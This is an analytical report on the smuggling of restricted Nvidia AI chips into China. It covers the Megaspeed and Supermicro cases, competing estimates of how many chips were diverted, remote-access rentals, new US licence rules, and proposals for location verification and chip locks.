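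The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports. They would fill 6,250 eight-GPU servers or almost 700 NVL72 racks. Epoch AI infers that most were Blackwell chips, which Nvidia sells in both forms.

A gap between two counts doesn't prove diversion. Some of the hardware may have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia had not visited, and the inspections may have come before the last imports. If Megaspeed moved servers from Malaysia to Indonesia, they could also appear twice in customs records. But a gap of 50,000 is hard to explain in these ways alone, and American officials also found that Megaspeed's imports didn't match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed, Tom's Hardware reported.

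Huang told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that the inspections had raised concerns. He said Nvidia's staff had the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", Mollman reports. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In late 2025, however, an Nvidia spokesperson reportedly said that it had found no evidence of diversion. Both statements can be literally true, because Nvidia could not have found evidence in boxes it did not open. But the spokesperson's statement gave no indication that Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed.

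Jensen Huang's view of Megaspeed deserves less weight than a disinterested executive's because he has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who used to run the company. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in December that the Justice Department had no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law. Prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang, although the Associated Press reported that she appears to match a person prosecutors call "Owner-1".

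Megaspeed denies the allegations of diversion. It says it complies with American export controls, is conducting an internal inquiry and runs a "legitimate and lawful business". Singapore's government is investigating possible violations.

Some warning signs were documented before anyone inspected a data centre. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, notes that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed from a holding company linked to Alice Huang to a new Singaporean one. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, enough to buy about 17 B200 servers at the later American price, but went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips with outside financing.

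After Nvidia's direct sales to Megaspeed ended, McGuire reports that Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including the American rack builder Aivres. Nvidia's list of barred customers covers only part of the market unless the companies that build servers with its chips follow it too.

### Whether Megaspeed was Company-1

Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that Megaspeed and Company-1 appeared to be different firms, because Megaspeed's reported suppliers were Aivres and Nvidia, not Supermicro. Later evidence supports this, as people familiar with the case told Bloomberg in May that Company-1 was OBON Corp., a Bangkok company involved in Thailand's national AI programme. The American authorities have not publicly accused OBON, and Bloomberg could not reach it for comment. The same sources said that some of OBON's servers went to the Chinese technology company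 Alibaba, which denied any involvement.

Based on the December indictment, Company-1 and Megaspeed are almost certainly separate companies. Company-1 was at one point Supermicro's 11th most profitable customer, while Megaspeed allegedly could not become a customer. Supermicro also put the two firms on hold at different times. However, prosecutors now allege that purchases for both were part of the same conspiracy.

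Epoch AI's list of Megaspeed's suppliers now looks incomplete. If the allegations are true, Megaspeed also sought Supermicro servers through Shao and a Japanese intermediary. Some of these servers could have gone straight to China without appearing in the Malaysian and Indonesian customs records.

### How many checks officials can make

An end-use check is a visit by officials or the seller to confirm that equipment is where its owner declared it to be. The Commerce Department makes some checks before it grants a licence and others, called post-shipment verifications, after delivery. The December 2025 inspection of Company-1 was a post-shipment verification.

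The US Bureau of Industry and Security reported completing more than 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, across all controlled goods and countries. It had about a dozen export control officers abroad, only one of whom covered Southeast Asia. Other American officials make some of the visits, but if the dozen officers had made them all, each would have completed about 125 that year, or one every two working days. These figures predate most of the large AI cases, and the bureau may have more staff now.

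With so few inspectors, only a small fraction of the sites that hold controlled equipment can be visited, and the inspectors have to choose which. Large orders help them choose, because a buyer of 2,000 servers stands out in sales records much more than a buyer of two. A separate order, worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, according to a press account that Epoch AI quotes. But Epoch AI counts that order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted, so the inspection may not have been enough to prevent diversion.

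Until November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore didn't need an American licence for AI chips, so officials had no licence applications listing the end users. They had to find suspicious buyers through export filings, tips and sellers' records.

A visit also shows only where equipment is that day. The smugglers who reportedly supplied DeepSeek waited for an inspection to finish before dismantling the servers. Tom's Hardware reports that in other cases people removed the accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) from servers after inspection. The chassis can then stay where the inspector saw it while the valuable part leaves. A ship can travel from Malaysia to southern China in about a week, so even monthly visits would leave enough time to move a rack.

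Officials normally need the host government's consent to visit, and often the site owner's cooperation, so the owner gets some warning. In the Supermicro case, Sun and the other broker knew about the inspection early enough to relabel the replicas.

Seller audits can be more frequent, but the people who run them may want the sale to go ahead. The alleged schemes at Supermicro and in Keelung both involved sales staff who helped a customer pass inspection. McGuire argues that the Megaspeed affair shows the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies. That seems right, though the government would need far more inspectors to replace them.

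### Servers that turned up in tax and trade records

Investigators have often found diverted hardware without seeing it. Bloomberg found invoice records from China's tax authority for about 300 servers with restricted Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. Sharetronic, a Chinese firm that sells and rents out AI servers, had obtained the servers and sold them to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million. Most were a Supermicro model, and 32 came from Dell. Bloomberg could not tell where Sharetronic had got them.

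Small consignments can also leave a trace. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which was close to the price of one eight-GPU server at the time.

The GB300 rack in Shanghai was also discovered through records, and its weight did not help. Its price may have helped, since owners are more likely to borrow against expensive equipment, insure it or record it in detail.

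Records also have gaps. In March 2025 Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said that investigators had traced some servers to Malaysia but did not know whether the servers had stayed there, according to Fortune (2025). He had asked Malaysia and the United States for help. Each country's customs service sees only its own part of the route, and a false description in one country can prevent all of them from tracing the equipment.

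### Getting the equipment back

Finding equipment is useful for recovery mainly if somebody with authority over it finds it in time.

| Equipment | How it came to light | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Vectra turbine for a Russian oil platform | European customs officials reportedly questioned the delivery | Returned to the United States |
| 50 H200 GPUs | American law enforcement stopped an alleged smuggling attempt | Government seeks to confiscate them |
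| Siemens turbines | Journalists recognised them in a Crimean port | Entered service in Crimea |
| Balli's Boeing 747s | They flew under Iranian flight numbers | Conspiracy allegedly continued for 15 months after the first warnings |
| Sharetronic's servers | Chinese tax invoices | Sold to a subsidiary in Shenzhen |
| GB300 rack | Serial number in loan documents | Served as collateral in Shanghai |

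The authorities recovered the Vectra turbine and stopped the H200s before either reached its intended user. Fortune also reports that American law enforcement disrupted an alleged attempt to smuggle ten HPE "supercomputers" with H100 GPUs. In each case, the goods were still where a cooperative government could reach them.

Even if American officials know the serial number of a server or rack in China and the exact building it is in, an American court can't send anyone to collect it, and American inspectors can't enter the data centre without the Chinese government's consent. Chinese law doesn't treat the equipment as contraband if the importer has paid the tariffs.

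Late discovery can still stop further sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's hold on Company-1 came after the alleged $510 million of shipments, but it cut off a customer that had been buying an average of more than $1 billion of servers a year. Nvidia's decision to drop Megaspeed was less effective because other sellers kept supplying it.

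## How many AI servers were diverted, and in what form

Inspectors and journalists find only some of the diverted equipment, so any total is an estimate. Epoch AI made the most detailed one in April 2026. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Newer chips count for more, so the median estimate for the number of chips is lower, at 466,000.

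The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity but a third of China's. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", which may therefore be fair about its own sales but misleading about China.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI makes one estimate from cases of diversion and another from the resale market in China, then combines them. The diversion estimate starts with a database of 12 alleged schemes from 2024 and 2025, which leaves out attempts known to have failed. The 12 schemes add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, together 89% of the total. The other ten range from 10,000 H100s down to six A100s linked to a college student.

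Some of these chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI discounts the allegations. It assumes that between half and all of the servers in the Supermicro case arrived, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 unlocated chips. It also assumes that reports in general are about 80% accurate. Taking the middle of each range gives:

*(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000*

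The last step is to divide by the share of all diversion that has been discovered. Nobody knows this share, but Epoch AI's median estimate is 25%, partly because investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

| Share of diversion detected | Total if every alleged chip arrived | Total after the discounts |
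|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The last column is simplified, but it is close to Epoch AI's own simulation, which gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Lowering the detection rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the estimate by eight, while the discounts roughly halve it.

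A single detection rate may not suit a database dominated by two schemes. A 25% rate implies three times as much undetected diversion as detected, which would have to include several more schemes as large as those two or an enormous number of small ones. If investigators notice billion-dollar schemes more often than small ones, 25% is too low for the two schemes that make up most of the database, and the estimated total is too high.

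The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, which fits newspaper investigations that found 70 to 100. It assumes most dealers sell 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Near the middle of these ranges, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, which would bring the total to 146,000. Its final median estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips.

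This method may count the same chips twice when one dealer sells to another and both report them, and the Shenzhen market of 2026 had far more middlemen than servers. The range of sales per dealer is also so wide that the estimate is very uncertain. For all years together, the median is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Combining the two estimates narrows the range because their errors partly cancel, but only to the extent that those errors are independent. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published range.

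### Estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (Grunewald and Fist, 2025, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*). The newsletter ChinaTalk used that estimate for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025.

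| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 |

(All figures are medians in H100-equivalents. Yearly medians need not add up to the median total.)

CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips appears twice with different figures because Epoch AI allows for the older A100s among them, while ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts every chip as an H100. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

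The three estimates are not independent. Epoch AI's resale model follows CNAS on the number of dealers and largely on their sales, and Epoch AI received feedback from the people behind the other two estimates. All three also draw on the same few newspaper investigations and prosecutions, so one new case can change the results a lot. When the Supermicro charges became public, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose by 30%, from 240,000.

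*AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) forecast that smugglers who aimed for large quantities could move about 5,500 chips in 2025, with a 95% range of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 280,000 chips, above the top of that range. Grunewald and Aird did foresee the method, describing cloud companies that would act as fronts, buy chips in bulk and send most of them to China.

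Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on counting cases or dealers. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $300,000 per server, the difference would pay for about 10,700 eight-GPU servers, or 85,000 GPUs. Smuggling may not explain the whole gap, because countries classify and value goods differently, and Malaysia may have recorded some servers as going to Hong Kong. But a gap this large on one route makes a total in the hundreds of thousands of chips more believable.

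### What came out in late 2026

Some later disclosures would raise Epoch AI's estimate and one would lower it. Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), but it has not said how many it found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they didn't have Megaspeed's servers, and prosecutors have since alleged diversion on Megaspeed's behalf. At 25% detection, the calculation above would give about 430,000 H100-equivalents if none of the 50,000 had gone to China, and 790,000 if all of them had.

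Grunewald also cites a report in The Information that Alice Huang helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more chips than Epoch AI's database records. At an average of $31,000 each, they were probably H100s or better. The report relies on two people who know her, and nobody has established how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. If they are mostly separate, Epoch AI was right to assume that very large schemes had gone undetected.

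The highest estimate is from SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million GPUs, but that allows only one kilowatt for each GPU and its share of the server. Nvidia's B200 server draws up to 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, so 1.5 gigawatts would correspond to about 840,000 B200s, or 2.1 million H100-equivalents. If the chips were all H100s, whose servers draw about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU, there would be 1.2 million. Both figures are far above Epoch AI's median, although SemiAnalysis's total may include shipments made in 2026.

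The older numbers remain in use for now. In late October, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) still cited a single estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025.

### Loose chips, servers and racks

Epoch AI lists how many chips each scheme involved, but not how they were packaged. Court documents and press reports provide much of that information. For example, two entries worth $140 million and $250 million add up to the $390 million of servers in a Singapore prosecution. The table assumes that the servers in the Supermicro case were eight-GPU machines, which fits the prosecutors' descriptions.

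| Form | Cases | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU servers | Supermicro, the Singapore prosecution, one broker's order | 159,000 | 57% |
| Boards and small lots of GPUs | Hao Global, Janford Realtor, two minor cases | 1,900 | 0.7% |
| Unknown | Megaspeed | 111,000 | 40% |
| Unknown | Three others | 8,400 | 3% |
| Confirmed rack-scale systems | None | 0 | 0% |

Loose GPUs probably make up a larger share of the real trade than of the known cases, because small consignments are less likely to lead to a prosecution or a news story. In December 2024 CNAS searched three Chinese online platforms and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Server sellers who stated their stock reported an average of about 1,200 GPUs, and card sellers about 400. If the other sellers held as much, servers contained about 70% of the GPUs on offer. This estimate is rough,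 because some listings were probably fake and large deals rarely appear on public websites.

Chinese universities and research institutes still buy restricted chips in small numbers. C4ADS found that they bought at least 56 for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts. Malaysia also intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

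If all the chips in Epoch AI's figure of 466,000 had travelled in eight-GPU servers, there would have been about 58,000 servers weighing 9,000 tonnes in total, as much as 45 of the turbines that went to Crimea.

Rack-scale systems account for very little of the database total. The GB300 rack in Shanghai contains about 180 H100-equivalents, less than a thousandth of that total. *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) refers to more than one rack, but Bloomberg traced only one to its manufacturer (Bonifacic, 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*). GIGABYTE says that rack was a licensed sample, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). If so, the case is little evidence of whether anyone could divert dozens of racks.

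A distributor claimed to have sold ten GB200 racks. If it did, those racks held only 3% of the roughly 24,000 chips that Epoch AI attributes to the $1 billion trade of mid-2025.

### Why so few racks have turned up

The lack of racks in the database is weak support for Huang's argument, because ten of the 12 cases involve only A100s, H100s and similar chips, which Nvidia never sold in an NVL72. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases are the two that could test it.

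In the Supermicro case, Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were B200s. Supermicro also sold racks, but the buyers evidently wanted eight-GPU servers. The largest documented shipments were also in April and May 2025, when few racks were available and most went to the biggest American technology companies, which have little reason to resell them.

The number of diverted racks we should expect to know about depends on how often the kind of company that diverts hardware could buy Blackwells in racks. Nobody has published that share, so only a rough calculation is possible. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, about half of them Blackwells. If 5% of the Blackwells sold to such companies came in racks, and the racks' size did not make them harder to divert, smugglers would have moved 7,000 GPUs in about 97 racks. If 25% of those racks were detected, about 24 would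 have come to light. The public record has fewer, with one confirmed rack and ten more that a distributor claimed to have sold. But if the share was 2%, the expected number falls to about ten, which is in line with the public record.

The Megaspeed case could settle the question. Nvidia's inspectors catalogued both servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites, so the unlocated chips may have been in either. If all 50,000 were in racks and went to China, racks would account for 40% of the database, which would seriously weaken the weight claim. If Nvidia really has found the chips, the share of racks would stay close to zero. A count of Megaspeed's purchases by model would be more informative than another estimate of the total.

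Until then, the best evidence that size and complexity deter buyers comes from dealers and smugglers, who described to journalists a preference for servers over racks. The low number of confirmed racks is consistent with that preference but is only weak further evidence for it.

### Using the equipment where it stands

Chinese companies don't have to bring a rack into China if they can use it remotely. ChinaTalk estimates that they had remote access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than twice its estimate for smuggling, and more than its estimate of what Chinese chipmakers had supplied. It is ChinaTalk's least certain figure, because cloud companies don't publish who their customers are. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 excludes remote use.

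The arrangements varied in how much control the Chinese company had. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only rents computing power from the American company Oracle, which runs a cluster for it in Johor, Malaysia. That cluster is the largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate. Megaspeed, by contrast, depended heavily on its Chinese customer Alibaba, which rented servers from it and reportedly also lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral.

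In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained AI models in local data centres and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). Their company had earlier rented the servers through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore became stricter about AI hardware, the data centre asked its client to register a Malaysian company instead, Tom's Hardware reports.

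This was largely lawful because the export rules covered the sale and shipment of chips, not their use over a network. From October 2023, a seller needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. But a company headquartered in Singapore could buy them without one, as McGuire explains, and then rent them to Chinese customers. The rental was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, though sanctions and bans on military use still applied. In August 2026 American officials were studying how Chinese firms rented chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). In November they restricted large rentals.

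The Malaysian case suggests that ChinaTalk is too pessimistic about using remote chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts they are much use because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but during training the GPUs mostly exchange data with one another inside the building, so it matters little that the engineers' employer is in China. Training one model on chips scattered across several countries would be much harder, and Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may also be an obstacle.

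Difficulty of transport was probably a minor reason for renting. Megaspeed entered the business in 2023, before Nvidia sold the NVL72, and outside China, Chinese companies rented the same eight-GPU servers that smugglers were already moving. Air freight for a rack is only about 0.3% of its price, so avoiding shipment saves little. Renting also let a company avoid the grey-market premium and the risk of seizure, and use hardware that Nvidia's partners had installed and would repair. If the rack's bulk and complexity encouraged renting, it was probably much more because racks are hard to install and service than because they are expensive to ship.

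Remote use seems to be more common for racks than for chips in general. One Chinese start-up had access to 32 racks in Indonesia, while only one rack in China has a confirmed serial number. But a company that rents legally has less to hide than one that smuggles, so journalists are more likely to learn about its racks.

The November restriction could help separate the two explanations. More racks should now turn up in China if Chinese firms left them abroad mainly because renting was legal, but few should if the racks' size and complexity kept them out. The test will be imperfect because the same rule also requires licences for new chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia and other countries, which leaves fewer racks to divert.

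## Controls that replace reliance on size

The rule the Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 applies equally to a 29 kg compute tray and a 1.5-tonne rack. So do most other measures against diversion that officials, legislators and researchers have proposed. They rely on permission, signals, software locks or inspections, and size matters only where it makes a check easier.

### Licences for five countries

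Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The requirement also covers resale within each country. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries with a high risk of diversion.

The lack of such a requirement made Greg Lui's alleged shipments, Megaspeed's imports and Company-1's orders easier. If Megaspeed had had to apply, officials could have asked why it needed billions of dollars' worth of chips. In late 2023 it had no customers and no experience of running data centres, according to McGuire.

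A licence requirement is only as good as the checking behind it, as Toshiba Machine's false application showed.

Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the sale. This lets officials concentrate on less familiar buyers, but an American address is weak evidence that a buyer is honest. Alan Hao Hsu's company was in Texas, and the firm that bought the Vectra turbine was in Georgia. Diversion may also shift to places not on the list, such as Taiwan and Japan, which were both on the alleged route in the Keelung case. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

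Another gap, according to McGuire, is that American export controls don't prohibit the sale of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, so companies can supply Aivres without a licence. McGuire calls Aivres the American affiliate of Inspur, which is on the Entity List. Aivres would now need a licence to ship to a Singaporean company like Megaspeed. But officials would still not review the sale to Aivres, and they would have to rely on Aivres to apply for a licence before shipping abroad.

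Some of the compliance burden falls on honest buyers. Customers in Malaysia who had already passed checks by International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a hub there, now face what its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, called "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried about "vilifying an entire region" but said he was "all for it" if the rule helped get products to the right people, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Singapore's government was reviewing the rule the day after its release.

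### Limits on remote use

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

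The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers. A GPU in a GB200 rack scores about 40,000, so just over four racks reach the threshold. The 32 racks in Indonesia that the Chinese start-up has access to are far above it.

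Data centres that share work across a network count as one, and a centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips also needs a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence.

Under this part of the rule, Megaspeed would have needed a licence for the rental alone if it rented more than the threshold to Alibaba, and investigators would not have had to prove that any hardware had crossed a border.

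The rule exempts recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social media users see. ByteDance could plausibly claim this exemption for some of its computing in Malaysia, because TikTok relies on recommendations. But the same GPUs can also train other models, and an inspector can't tell by looking at them which job they are doing.

Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department issued the rule without the usual prior notice and comment. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Nvidia says it is applying the remote-access rules worldwide, but it also supports a law to authorise them, which suggests that their legal basis could be stronger.

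The large number of B300s offered for sale after the rule came out suggests that it may also encourage some diversion. Hardware already abroad that has lost its best customers is an obvious source for smugglers, so officials have more reason to track where it goes.

### Using signal delay to check a chip's location

Location verification is a technical method by which a chip or machine gives evidence of where it is. Satellite positioning works poorly inside a data centre, so most proposals for AI chips time a message instead. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond and no signal can go faster, so:

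*maximum distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

Suppose that the trusted server is in Singapore and the chip's declared site is nearby in Johor, Malaysia.

| Reply time | The chip is within | What this shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | It is in or near Singapore, so Johor is plausible |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | It is not in mainland China |
| 25 milliseconds | 3,750 km | It could be in Johor, Hong Kong or much of southern China |

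Sanya, at the southern end of China's Hainan island, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply in less than 13 milliseconds therefore rules out both Hainan and the mainland.

The method can show that a chip is near the server, but a slow reply doesn't prove that somebody has moved the chip, because a congested or indirect network also causes delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about two thirds of the speed of light. A reply from a chip in Bangkok, 1,400 km from Singapore, therefore takes at least 14 milliseconds, which is too slow to rule out that the chip is in Hainan. Thai data centres would need a trusted server closer to them.

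Relaying the message through another computer only adds delay, so it can't make a chip in Shanghai seem to be in Johor. The method fails if somebody copies the secret key out of the chip, and it can't locate a chip that never goes online. Inspectors can still use a missing response to decide which chips to ask about. The replica servers in the Supermicro case could not have signed any message, regardless of the stickers on them.

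### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, already does part of this. Nvidia first announced it as optional, in December 2025. An operator installs a small program on each server, which reports temperature, power, faults and workload to Nvidia. On newer GPUs, it also collects measurements that the chip signs with built-in certificates. Nvidia uses the measurements to check, daily or on demand, that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered.

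The signed check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Most known diversion cases involved Hopper or older chips, so the check is better suited to future cases than to finding chips that have already been diverted.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Operators can use it to show the bureau's auditors which products they have and where. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join the monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That would have affected Megaspeed, which was a certified partner.

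EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tracking tool estimates location from server data and signal delay. Nvidia's technical introduction explains the identity check in detail but gives no figure for how precisely the tool can locate a chip.

The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. It also depends on the operator to install the program and leave it running, which a front company that plans to send its servers straight to China has no reason to do. If every GPU had to report from its declared site by a deadline, such as 60 days after delivery, a buyer could not keep supposed servers in a warehouse for long without drawing attention.

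Huang told the Senate that Fleet Intelligence would "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", Mollman reports. A year earlier, Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The detection claim is easier to defend than the prevention claim, because the program only reads data and can't stop a server from working.

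### The Chip Security Act and objections to tracking

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some kind of location check for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and in November negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. The Commerce Department would choose among several methods, including data centre inspections, company declarations and signals that a GPU sends when it comes online.

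The department would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this is too slow. Rehman has no legal experience, but the deadline is clear from the bill's text. The complaint is reasonable because a year's delay could matter a lot at the rate of smuggling that Epoch AI estimates for 2025.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that when he discussed the technical details privately with Nvidia's staff, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his interview with MIT Technology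 Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account. But it now promotes Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify location, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in general. The association's doubts are more reasonable for buyers who don't cooperate, because they are harder to track.

In early December McGuire expected Congress to pass three export-control measures by the end of the year. Two of them would not provide a way to locate chips. The AI Overwatch Act would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

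Privacy is a stronger objection to Fleet Intelligence than to location checks in general. Data on how heavily a company uses its GPUs could reveal when it is training a new model, and some of Nvidia's customers are developing chips that compete with Nvidia's. A location check alone needs only the chip's identity, a signed reply and the time the reply took.

Any program that runs on thousands of servers is also a target for hackers. Nvidia has reduced this risk by publishing its program's source code and making the program unable to change a server's settings. A system that could shut chips down remotely would be much more dangerous, because an attacker who controlled it could stop many data centres at once.

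Chinese buyers may distrust American chips that report their location. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. When Nvidia introduced its monitoring service that December, it said that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. This distrust matters little for chips that no Chinese company can legally buy, since there are no lawful Chinese sales to lose. It matters more for the chips that Washington allows Nvidia to sell in China, and sales elsewhere could also suffer if buyers choose Chinese hardware to avoid monitoring by an American company.

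### Locks for machines that move

Some machine-tool makers do more than track their machines. DMG Mori, a German-Japanese company, fits machines with a sensor that detects relocation. A machine that has been moved stops working until the company unlocks it, so the company can ask where it is and who is using it. Such locks have made unauthorised moves harder, but they have sometimes failed.

A relocation lock would have hindered the smugglers who reportedly dismantled servers for DeepSeek after inspection. The lock would have to be on the GPU board, because a sensor in the chassis would stay behind when someone removed the board. Servers would also have to leave the factory locked and be unlocked only at the declared site. Otherwise the lock would not protect shipments that never reach that site, such as those in the Supermicro case.

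Researchers have proposed a version without a motion sensor, in which each chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid software licence signed by its maker or a regulator. Before renewing the licence, the maker or regulator would check the chip's location and owner. The ownership check is essential. Haas's payment lock failed as a control because it didn't include one.

The economics could be strong. Suppose that each permit lasts three months and that a smuggler diverts a B300 server just after a renewal. At the April 2026 rent of 190,000 yuan a month, the server would earn 570,000 yuan before it stopped. Without service or repair, but also without a lock, it would earn about 5.36 million yuan over three years. A buyer who thought there was an even chance of somebody breaking the lock would therefore expect about 3 million yuan:

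*0.5 × 5.36 million + 0.5 × 0.57 million = 2.97 million*

That is less than the 4 million yuan that a B300 server cost in China in late 2025. At that price, even an unreliable lock could have made the purchase unprofitable, unless rents had been much higher.

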